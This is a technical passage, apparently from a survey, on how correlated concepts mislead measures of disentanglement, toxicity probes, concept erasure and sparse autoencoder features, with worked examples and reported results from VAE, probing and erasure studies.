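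Träuble and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, each with six settings and five random seeds, on every combination of data set and correlation strength. This produced 180 models per combination, or 2,880 altogether, all trained without labels. They trained another 1,380 models on paired observations.

To see what a code represents, they varied it while holding the other codes fixed and looked at the decoded images. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D images, two codes typically shared size and viewing angle. One followed the major axis of the correlation, so that size and angle increased together. The other followed the minor axis, so that one increased as the other decreased. SAP can score these sum and difference codes higher than codes that represent each factor separately. Even the model with the best DCI score of the 180 at $\sigma=0.2$ mixed size and angle in this way.

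### Measuring how mixed a pair is

Träuble and colleagues then measured the mixing with a pairwise entanglement score, adapted from a procedure by Locatello and colleagues. The evaluator trains boosted trees to predict each factor from all the codes, as for DCI, and links each factor to each code, using the code's importance in that prediction as the link's strength. Links weaker than a threshold are then removed. The score for two factors is the highest threshold at which a chain of links still connects them.

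For the mixed encoder in the running example, the first code has an importance of 1 for toxicity and 0.64 for topic. The two factors stay connected until the threshold passes 0.64, so their score is 0.64. The separate encoder scores 0 if the trees always find the best split. If the trees consider one random code at each split, as in the earlier DCI calculation, it scores 0.32 on matched data and 0 on balanced data, so balanced data are the safer choice for this score too. With more than two factors, two of them can also be connected through a third, so a high score doesn't prove that one code represents both.

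The table gives the average score of the correlated pair over 180 models. The last column is the median score of the other pairs at $\sigma=0.2$.

| Correlated pair | Uncorrelated | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and angle | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D, colour and size | – | – | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D, colour and angle | – | – | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
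| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two joints | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and much smaller on the other two data sets, where the models separated the factors less well to begin with. Penalising dependence between codes did not prevent the effect. The β-TCVAE uses such a penalty, but its score for size and angle on Shapes3D still rose from 0.05 to 0.41.

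Träuble and colleagues also treated one factor of the correlated pair as a protected attribute and measured how unfair the predictions of the other factor were. The predictions became more unfair as the correlation grew stronger.

The models nevertheless generalized to combinations that had practically no chance of appearing in training. In the model with the best DCI score, the codes for these images extended the pattern of the training images in an orderly way, and the decoder could reconstruct the images. At least on Shapes3D, then, the codes for rare combinations were still mixed but remained meaningful, which answers the possible objection that an encoder may fail on balanced test data merely because some combinations are unfamiliar.

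### Why an average can hide a mixed pair

The usual scores, averaged over all the factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation increased, whether Träuble and colleagues computed them on correlated or uncorrelated data. They attribute this partly to the averaging.

This effect can be large for DCI. Suppose an encoder has one code for each of the six factors in Shapes3D, except that two codes mix size and angle equally. With six factors, each mixed code has a disentanglement of $1-\log_6 2=0.61$, and the other four have 1. The average is 0.87, which most readers would consider good. If the evaluator includes only size and angle, the logarithm has base 2 and the score is 0.

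A drop from 1 to 0.87 is also easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. In Locatello and colleagues' study of uncorrelated data, the choice of method and regularisation strength together explained only 59% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from the random seed.

When Träuble and colleagues restricted the scores to the correlated pair, only DCI tracked the mixing, while the others showed a weak trend or none. The FactorVAE score can be perfect when the codes are the correlated factors, so it would not reflect the dependence. MIG and SAP do not penalise one code for representing several factors.

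An evaluator should therefore report a score for each pair of factors. Six factors make 15 pairs and ten make 45, so the results fit in a small table. A two-factor DCI or the pairwise entanglement score would work, as long as the table also gives each pair's correlation in the training data. The uncorrelated pairs in the same model are one baseline, but the same pair in a model trained on uncorrelated data is a better one. The baseline matters on MPI3D, for example, where the two joints scored 0.20 under strong correlation but also scored 0.16 without any.

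It also helps to name the suspect pairs before looking at the results, because the largest of 45 noisy scores will look bad even if nothing is wrong.

### Repairing a trained model with a few labels

If a VAE has encoded the sum and difference of two factors, a linear map can still recover each factor. Träuble and colleagues used a small number of labelled images to find the two codes most important for the correlated factors. They then fitted a linear regression from those codes to the factors and replaced the codes with its predictions.

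| Labelled images | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and angle, σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Size and angle, σ = 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 100 labels, but at the stronger correlation the pair remained about twice as entangled as the others. The regression itself may be one reason, because on noisy, correlated data it uses each factor to help predict the other.

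The repair can fail if the mixing involves more than two codes, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. For these cases, Träuble and colleagues replaced the regression with a small neural network and used 1,000 labels. This lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. They drew the labelled images from uncorrelated data, so someone with only correlated data would first have to find enough examples of the rare combinations.

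### Training on paired observations

Training on paired images worked better than correcting a model after training. Träuble and colleagues trained β-VAEs on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without labels showing which one. The method finds the code that differs most between the two images and averages each of the other codes across the pair, so that the two images can differ in only one code.

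The pairs did not break the correlation. When size was the factor that changed, its new value came from the sizes likely at the given angle, so it usually changed very little. Even so, the 360 models trained this way were much better disentangled, and at every correlation strength many had a perfect DCI score. Although DCI is an average, a completely mixed pair would have limited it to about 0.87, so a perfect score is convincing here.

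Another 1,020 models were trained on pairs in which an intervention had changed a factor. In the first version, the two correlated factors had a common cause, so either could take any value. In the second, one factor caused the other, and only the cause could vary freely. The results were similar. Paired observations thus reduced mixing under several assumptions about the correlation's source, but all these tests used simple images and pairs that differed in exactly one factor.

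### Training for factorised support

Roth and colleagues used neither labels nor pairs. They tested their penalty for missing combinations of code values on more than 20,000 models, with as many as three correlated pairs at once or one factor correlated with all the others. Their value of $\sigma$ for the pairs was 0.1, which corresponds to a linear correlation of about 0.94. They computed DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated test data. The medians for Shapes3D were:

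| Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| One pair | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| One factor with all the others | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The first column supports the explanation based on averaging. Correlating one pair of factors very strongly left the ordinary β-VAE's score unchanged, while correlating three pairs, which involve all six factors, halved it.

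The penalty improved scores in every row, even without correlation, so not all of the gain comes from handling dependence better. Roth and colleagues report only averages in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the model separated the factors in each correlated pair. Scores were also much lower on other datasets. With one correlated pair, the penalty raised DCI from 0.10 to 0.20 on dSprites and from 0.21 to 0.28 on MPI3D.

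In another experiment, Roth and colleagues varied the correlation in both the training and the test data. The penalty improved disentanglement for every combination they tried on Shapes3D. It helped only a little with predicting the factors when the training and test data were similar, but helped more as they became more different.

The penalty can also be used to score models without labels. Models whose codes covered more of the possible combinations on the training data tended to be better disentangled on the test data, although this relationship was weaker when the factors were strongly correlated. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable way to choose good models without labels, so even an imperfect score is useful.

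### Training for conditional independence

Funke and colleagues' method needs labels during training. It gives each factor its own group of codes and trains a discriminator network to detect dependence between the groups. The method produces examples without dependence by taking images with the same value of one factor and shuffling the other factors' codes among them. The encoder learns to make the real and shuffled codes indistinguishable.

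They trained models with two codes on the correlated celebrity photographs, five for each method, and computed the usual scores on uncorrelated photographs.

| Score | Ordinary training | Independent codes | Conditionally independent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| MIG | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| FactorVAE score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

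With only two factors, there are no other pairs to mask the mixing, and uncorrelated test data remove the bias in MIG and SAP. The same method does best on all three scores that distinguish the methods. The FactorVAE score does not distinguish them because every method gets the maximum score.

Funke and colleagues report even higher scores for ten artificial attributes, with a DCI of 0.998 for conditional independence, compared with 0.413 for ordinary training. Because they already knew the ideal solution for that task and used it directly, the result confirms that this solution scores well but is weaker evidence that an encoder would find it through training.

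### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have been smaller than those of Träuble and Roth and their colleagues, and have produced conflicting results on how well the remedies work. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) still trains on the full, uncorrelated Shapes3D grid, as the standard protocol requires.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* assumes, like Roth and colleagues, that every combination of factors is possible. Its method instead swaps codes between two images and trains the model to turn the result into a realistic image. The main comparison uses standard benchmarks such as Shapes3D and MPI3D, so it does not show how well the method works when factors are correlated.

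*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) tests normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that learn the distribution of the data. The method constrains the network so that changes in different codes move the observation in perpendicular directions. With this constraint, the models generally recovered the factors, even dependent ones. Flows without it learned the distribution but typically mixed the factors. This is encouraging for data whose true factors also move the observation in perpendicular directions, but toxicity and topic may not do so.

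Hu and Chen report the least favourable results. They compared their own method with Funke's, Roth's and others on seven data sets. On the three image data sets, they created correlations between the labels and between finer categories hidden within a label, then tested on reversed correlations. On the other four data sets, which contain sensor recordings, they tested on people or operating conditions absent from the training data.

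| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Funke's method | Roth's method | Hu and Chen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 79% | 59% | 67% | 85% |
| Coloured clothing | 78% | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dogs and backgrounds | 56% | 53% | 47% | 68% |
| Human activity (UCI-HAR) | 71% | 71% | 67% | 86% |
| Human activity (RealWorld) | 65% | 65% | 49% | 71% |
| Human activity (HHAR) | 81% | 80% | 78% | 88% |
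| Machine faults | 73% | 79% | 75% | 91% |

Roth's method did worse than ordinary training on six of the seven data sets. Funke's was clearly worse on two and clearly better only on machine faults. These figures measure accuracy on one factor, which can fall even when the encoder doesn't mix factors. The image data sets also contain the kind of hidden correlation that Hu and Chen's method addresses. Even so, the results show that a method can pass a test with simple correlations and fail when the labels are too coarse.

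Hu and Chen's artificial two-factor example also shows a limit of comparing test sets. Funke's method had almost the same accuracy on matched, uncorrelated and reversed data, which suggests that it had stopped relying on the second factor. But its accuracy was low on all three, because it had also discarded information about the factor it was supposed to predict.

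## Testing whether a toxicity probe reads toxicity or topic

A language model's activations are lists of thousands of numbers, and a concept rarely has a single number to itself. To look for toxicity, researchers usually train a linear probe, which learns a weight for each number and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. In most labelled text, toxicity is correlated with particular topics, groups or dialects, so a probe can score well by detecting one of those instead.

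### Why toxicity goes with topic in labelled text

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample contains few abusive examples. Some teams therefore search for topics that attract abuse, which makes the abuse label correlate with the topic. In one widely used collection of 16,165 tweets, many are about women as football commentators. The words most strongly associated with abuse in that collection include "commentator", "football" and "announcer", whereas in a nearly random sample of tweets they are swear words and insults.

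Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the football-heavy collection and ran it on 500 other tweets that contained "football" or "sport". It marked 70% of them as abusive, although a manual check found that at most 5% were. Its F1 score, where 100 means no missed abuse and no false alarms, was 80.5 on held-out tweets from its own collection and between 53 and 62 on five other collections. Authorship is also a confound, because a single account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and balancing the topics would not fix that.

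Words for social groups have the same effect. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found the word "gay" in 3% of toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but in only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so roughly 60% of the comments containing the word were toxic. Their classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

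Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) later collected 1.8 million comments for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* and had people label the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them. Overall, 8% of comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people, 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 14% of those that mentioned women. Only about 2% of the comments with group labels mention homosexual people, so the linear correlation between mentioning them and toxicity is about 0.1. A correlation can therefore be weak over a whole collection even when the comments that contain a rare word are strongly biased toward toxicity.

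The evidence on dialect is harder to interpret. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a public toxicity classifier gave tweets in African American English an average score of 0.279 and text in standard English an average of 0.148. The comparison does not hold content fixed, so some of the gap may come from what people were writing about.

Newer models have similar problems. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) describes a hate speech classifier, built on a large language model's embeddings, that tends to mark harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hate. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text without the hate. The models refused more often when the text targeted a nationality, a religion or a political ideology,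 but also when it was more toxic, so differences in toxicity may explain part of the pattern.

### What a 90% accurate probe may have learned

A probe trained on the running example's 1,000 texts might track toxicity or topic. The table compares three possible toxicity probes. The noisy probe tracks toxicity but gets a random 10% of texts wrong.

| Accuracy | Toxicity probe | Noisy toxicity probe | Topic probe |
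|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, politics (450) | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Harmless, cooking (450) | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Toxic, cooking (50) | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Harmless, politics (50) | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| **Matched test set** | **100%** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Balanced test set** | **100%** | **90%** | **50%** |

On matched data, the noisy probe and the topic probe have the same accuracy. This matters because researchers use probe accuracy to draw conclusions about models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares a model trained on ordinary web text with one whose training data included 25% from 4chan, an often abusive forum. Toxicity probes were more accurate on the second model (p = 0.0002), and the paper concludes that this model represents toxicity better. That may be right, but unless the test texts were balanced by topic, a model that had only learned more about the topics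 of toxic text could produce the same result.

Searching for the single feature that correlates best with a toxicity label can go wrong in the same way. In the running example, a politics feature correlates at 0.8 with toxicity, while a toxicity feature that is wrong for 15% of texts correlates at 0.7, so the search would return the politics feature. On balanced data, the correlation is 0 for the politics feature and 0.7 for the toxicity feature.

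Written descriptions of features are no more reliable. If someone describes the politics feature after reading ten random texts that activate it, nine will be toxic on average, and there is a 35% chance that all ten are. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) instead identifies toxic directions in a model by comparing the words they promote with a list of bad words. This should find swearing, but much abuse contains no swear words. In the three topic-based collections that Wiegand and colleagues examined, 49% to 67% of abusive posts contained no word from their lexicon of abuse.

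A biased classifier can also mislead anyone who uses it to judge steering, which means changing a feature inside a language model to change what the model does. Suppose the classifier scores texts by topic, and steering makes every text about cooking without changing its tone. Measured toxicity falls from 50% to zero, even though half the texts are still toxic. A probe can't serve as an independent check if it learned from the same classifier. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), for example, takes its probe's labels from an existing toxicity classifier, so the probe can learn that classifier's mistakes.

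### Accuracy in each of the four cells

The simplest test is to report accuracy separately for each combination of toxicity and topic. Even 50 texts for each rare combination are enough to distinguish 0% accuracy from 90%.

Direct evidence on toxicity and topic is thin, because most of the measurements above come from text classifiers, and none of them crosses the two concepts in a language model's activations. The clearest four-cell test of an activation probe concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and casual chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. She added casual prompts from a dialogue test and real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, then tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.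 Converted to accuracy, her results are:

| Accuracy | Trained on the two usual cells | Trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 100% | 100% |
| Test, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Average | 51% | 98% |

The usual probe detected format almost perfectly but purpose hardly at all. Length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. The second probe's success is weaker evidence because its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources.

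Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, compute a spuriousness score from accuracy on the rare cells. They divide a probe's accuracy on these cells by that of a clean probe, and the score is the ratio's distance from 1. An evaluator can get a clean toxicity probe by training on political texts only, where topic can't help. The topic probe then scores 1. The noisy toxicity probe scores 0 if the clean probe is also 90% accurate, so the score doesn't penalise a probe just because the task is hard.

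### Subgroup scores

AUC depends only on how the scores rank the texts, so unlike accuracy, it doesn't change with the threshold the evaluator sets. But overall AUC on matched data, like accuracy, can be high for a probe that reads topic instead of toxicity. The topic probe's AUC is 0.90.

Dixon and colleagues tried to solve this with pinned AUC. For each group, the evaluator mixes comments that mention the group with an equal number drawn from the whole data set and computes the AUC of the mixture. Similar values across groups were supposed to indicate a lack of bias. The same team withdrew its support in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), which reports that the score fails when the share of toxic comments differs between groups. In the running example, the topic probe's pinned AUC for each topic is 0.50 on balanced data but 0.86 on matched data, which makes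 the probe look both accurate and fair.

Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three scores that each compare only two of the four cells. With politics as the subgroup and cooking as the background, the topic probe gets these values:

| Score | Cells compared | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | toxic politics with harmless politics | 0.5 |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | toxic cooking with harmless politics | 0 |
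| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | toxic politics with harmless cooking | 1 |

The BPSN of 0 means that the probe ranks every harmless political text above every toxic cooking text. The overall AUC still looks good because only 1% of the toxic–harmless pairs in matched data are of this kind, while 81% are of the kind that BNSP measures. The three separate scores don't depend on how common each cell is.

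These scores revealed a fault in an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity scoring service. On simple sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it could tell toxic sentences with the word from harmless ones. But its BPSN was only 0.43, which means a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later version, trained with additional harmless text containing words like this, had a BPSN of 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mostly in short ones, for which the developers had added the most text.

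The effect of extra training text depends on how it is chosen. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to their training data. The AUC on their artificial sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960 when they chose passages to balance the group words, but fell from the same baseline to 0.946 when they chose passages at random.

A bias can matter even when it is too small to change these AUCs, so Borkan and colleagues also compare harmless comments that mention a group with other harmless comments. For "bisexual", BPSN AUC improved from 0.97 to 0.99 between the two Perspective versions, but the chance that a harmless sentence with the word outscored another harmless sentence rose from 85% to 91%. A site that sends its highest-scoring comments to moderators would still send harmless sentences with the word more often than other harmless sentences.

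### Balanced tests with gender and profession

Balanced test sets are hard to build when some combinations are rare, but researchers can easily build them for gender and profession using Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled for both. Among the pairs that have been measured well in work on language-model activations, gender and profession are the closest substitute for toxicity and topic.

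*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) trains a probe only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, and tests it on all four combinations of gender and profession. On the two training combinations, each answer is right for both gender and profession or wrong for both. On female professors and male nurses, each answer is right for exactly one. So if the probe makes no errors on the training combinations, its accuracies for gender and profession average 75%, whichever concept it follows. A probe that follows only gender gets 100% for gender and 50% for profession.

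When two concepts always agree in the training data, the data don't determine which one a probe learns, so the result depends on details largely unrelated to either concept, such as the model, batch size and learning rate. With Pythia-70M, a small language model, the probe mostly followed gender. With Gemma-2-2B and a large training batch, the probe's accuracy for gender was below 55%. A high learning rate made the outcome vary between runs.

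*SAEBench* (2025) uses such a probe to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as many features, few of them active at once. The test has four steps:

1. Train a biased probe on the two combinations in which gender and profession agree.
2. Train a second probe for gender alone, and use it to find the autoencoder features that matter most for gender.
3. Remove those features from the activations.
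4. Measure whether the biased probe now predicts profession more accurately on balanced data.

If the autoencoder keeps gender and profession in different features, removing the gender features should raise the probe's accuracy for profession. But a probe that already predicts profession well has little room to improve, however good the autoencoder is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also reports that the result depends on the batch size and the penalty used to train the probe. Reports of the score should therefore include the biased probe's accuracy for both concepts before removal.

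### New topics and reversed correlations

A balanced test on politics and cooking doesn't show what a probe will do with texts about football. Several recent studies have found that probes transfer poorly. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. The probes did reasonably well on new texts from the collections they had trained on but failed on other collections, apparently because they had learned which languages and topics went with high grades. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tried to prevent such failures by giving a deception probe only some of the main directions of variation in the activations. It ranked the directions once using the training data and once using the new data, but neither ranking identified the right ones.

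Poor transfer to a new topic doesn't alone prove that a probe reads topic, because the two collections may also differ in style, length or their definition of abuse. A topic probe can also seem to transfer well. If it scores football texts like cooking texts, it will label them all harmless and be 95% accurate when only 5% are toxic. The test set for the new topic needs enough toxic and harmless texts to measure both how often the probe misses toxic texts and how often it flags harmless ones.

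*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) generated about 364,000 artificial posts in which the target is statistically independent of the hateful expression. It also provides eight tests of about 1,000 manually checked posts each, including one kind of test whose targets are absent from the training data. These tests differ from the training data in known ways, so a drop in performance on them is easier to interpret than a drop between two unrelated datasets.

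A reversed test set is even harder, and the topic probe would be only 10% accurate on it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to eight probes meant to detect a language model's false statements. In one test, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. A probe that reads obedience instead of truth will rate the false answer as more truthful. A second test reverses the usual link between truth and how likely the model is to produce an answer, and a third reverses the usual link between truth and the beliefs of a character the model is playing.

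All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, adding examples in which answers conflict with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests. Its success on the formatting test is unsurprising because of the added examples, but its success on the other two is better evidence that breaking one correlation can help with others.

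### Edited text pairs

A probe can classify texts correctly in all four combinations of toxicity and topic and still use topic. Kumar and colleagues prove that a linear probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between two classes can use a correlated concept even when the intended concept alone would give perfect accuracy. It does so if the correlated concept also separates the texts nearest the boundary. Logistic regression approaches this kind of probe after long training on separable data.

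For example, suppose toxicity varies in strength. The common texts are mild, with a toxicity code of 1 or −1, and the rare ones are extreme, with a code of 3 or −3. Topic is 1 for politics and −1 for cooking. A probe that uses only toxicity leaves the mild texts at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both codes equally puts every text at a distance of 1.41, so training selects it. This probe is 100% accurate in all four cells, but a mildly toxic text about cooking, with codes (1, −1), would land exactly on its boundary.

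Minimally edited pairs of texts show whether a probe reads toxicity or topic. When an editor changes only the topic of a mildly toxic political text to cooking, the equal-weight probe's score falls from 1.41 to 0, while a pure toxicity probe's score stays the same. A second set of edits should change the tone and keep the topic, because a broken probe that always returns the same score would pass the first test.

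Kumar and colleagues checked how well four-cell accuracy agrees with the effects of edits, using artificial sentences in which they could change one concept at a time. Across their classifiers, the spuriousness score correlated at 0.83 with the change in prediction after an edit, so four-cell accuracy is a fair substitute when editing is impossible.

When Devbunova first used a language model to rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, some rewrites included answers by mistake. The probe mistook 55–70% of those rewrites for tests. After she removed the answers, it mistook 94–95% for tests, so the answers had hidden much of the probe's flaw.

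Researchers also use pairs to build probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives one from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. The matching removes many confounds, but the probe may still respond to particular words, such as "benchmark", and 16 pairs can't cover many phrasings. More pairs are useful for testing a probe. If none of 60 randomly chosen edits changes the prediction, such edits probably change it less than 5% of the time.

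### Erasing topic from the activations

An evaluator who can't edit the texts can try editing the activations instead. They can use concept erasure to remove the information about topic, then check whether the toxicity probe still works. The result is easy to misread when topic and toxicity are correlated.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that hides a concept from every linear classifier. It rests on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation, or equivalently, when the activations have zero covariance with the concept. The formula is

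$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x]).$$

$W$ rescales the activations to have equal variance in all directions, $P$ keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the activation.

If the separate encoder uses values of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, erasing topic changes its codes from $(A, B)$ to $(A-0.8B,\ 0)$. The first code is then the mixture that Łazęcka and Szczurek's formulas gave for a toxicity code uncorrelated with topic. The last column of the table shows a different kind of erasure, explained below.

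| Kind of text | Number | Before | Topic erased overall | Topic erased within each toxicity class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, politics | 450 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Harmless, cooking | 450 | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−1, −0.8) |
| Toxic, cooking | 50 | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Harmless, politics | 50 | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−1, −0.8) |

After the overall erasure, the sign of the first code still shows whether each text is toxic. But the code's correlation with toxicity is only 0.6, and an evaluator who looked only at the correlation might conclude that much of what the code encoded was topic.

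With noisy codes, accuracy is misleading too. If the toxicity code has random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe that splits it at zero is 98% accurate before topic is erased, without using topic at all. After the erasure, splitting the remainder at zero is at most 69% accurate, because the common texts now lie only 0.2 from the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues observed this kind of damage with an older erasure method, which trains a probe for the unwanted concept, removes the probe's direction and repeats. If a topic probe weighted the two codes equally, the first step would leave only $A-B$, which is 0 for all 900 common texts. Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers trained not to use the unwanted concept, so erasing it should have changed nothing. But when the task was to spot contradictions in a standard set of sentence pairs, and the unwanted concept was the presence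 of negation words, accuracy dropped to chance at every level of correlation above zero. Stopping early could leave the classifier more dependent on the unwanted concept, because partial erasure mixed the two concepts.

They recommend running any erasure method on a classifier known not to rely on the erased feature. For toxicity, that could be a probe trained only on political texts. If erasing topic lowers its accuracy as much as that of the probe under test, the drop is not evidence that the probe under test relies on topic.

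Erasure can also leave topic information behind. In the running example, the remainder still determines the topic, since 0.2 and −1.8 occur only for politics and −0.2 and 1.8 only for cooking. A nonlinear classifier can recover the topic from these values, and so can a linear classifier applied only to toxic texts, where a threshold at 1 separates the two topics perfectly. The formula guarantees that a linear topic probe performs at chance on the data used for the erasure, so that result is not evidence that the topic information is gone.

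*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when two concepts are correlated. A representation that hides topic from linear classifiers both overall and within each toxicity class must also lose its linear information about toxicity. The method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) keeps the covariance with the wanted concept unchanged, but it does not avoid the conflict. In the running example, it only multiplies the remainder by 2.8, so the correlation with toxicity stays at 0.6.

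*LEACE*, for example, erased gender from the representations of biographies in BERT, an older language model. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical difference between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158, reversing most of the gain in fairness.

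To test whether a toxicity probe uses topic information that toxicity doesn't already provide, it is better to erase topic within each toxicity class, as He and colleagues propose. In the running example this leaves $(A,\ 0.8A)$, the last column of the table. The toxicity code is intact, and texts with the same toxicity have identical representations. A probe can still guess the topic with 90% accuracy, but only because toxicity predicts it. The evaluator needs both labels to fit the erasure but not to apply it.

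So far the evidence for this method comes from images. He and colleagues tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube in chest X-rays while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After erasure across all patients together, an attacker who saw only the erased data did worse at detecting tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis, which would usually count as success. But an attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost in the overall erasure, with similar leakage.

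## Testing sparse autoencoder features and steering when concepts are correlated

Probes and concept erasure need labels for every concept they handle. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, which makes it attractive for language models whose concepts nobody has listed. Researchers need labels only afterwards, to check which concept each feature follows and what effects steering with it has.

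### What the training objective rewards

An SAE has an encoder that turns an activation vector $a$ into features $f$ and a decoder that rebuilds the vector:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own decoder direction, and the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is added to every reconstruction. Training minimises the squared error plus a sparsity penalty,

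$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

A Top-K SAE has no penalty and instead keeps only the $k$ largest features for each input.

This objective has no term for concepts. Suppose the activations in the running example are $A\,d_1+B\,d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular directions of length one for toxicity and politics. An SAE with one feature per direction reconstructs the activations of every text, apart from a slight shrinkage caused by the penalty. But the 450 toxic political texts each need two active features. If the two decoder directions lean towards each other, those texts need smaller feature activations, and reconstruction gets worse only for the 100 rare texts. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is lowest when each direction leans about 14° towards the other. The toxicity feature's direction then contains a quarter as much politics as toxicity. On balanced data, the best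 lean is under 3°.

If the SAE has a third feature, it can use one feature for texts that are both toxic and political, and the other two for the rare texts that are only one or the other. This lowers the average total activation from 1 to 0.74. On balanced data, the average would also fall, but only to 0.85.

### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that the reconstruction error itself is a more serious cause of mixing. If an SAE has fewer features than the data have concepts, and the concepts are correlated, each feature absorbs part of the concepts that have no feature of their own.

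The running example shows why. Suppose the SAE has a single feature and the encoder uses it to detect toxicity perfectly.

| Encoder detects | Decoder direction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| toxicity | $d_1$ | 0.25 |
| toxicity | $d_1+0.8\,d_2$ | 0.09 |
| toxicity plus topic | $d_1+d_2$ | 0.05 |

In the first row, the bias can at best add half a unit of politics to every text. Predicting topic from toxicity, as in the second row, removes most of the error. The error is lowest in the third row, where the feature no longer detects toxicity alone. On balanced data, toxicity doesn't predict topic, so the pure direction is the best one for a toxicity detector.

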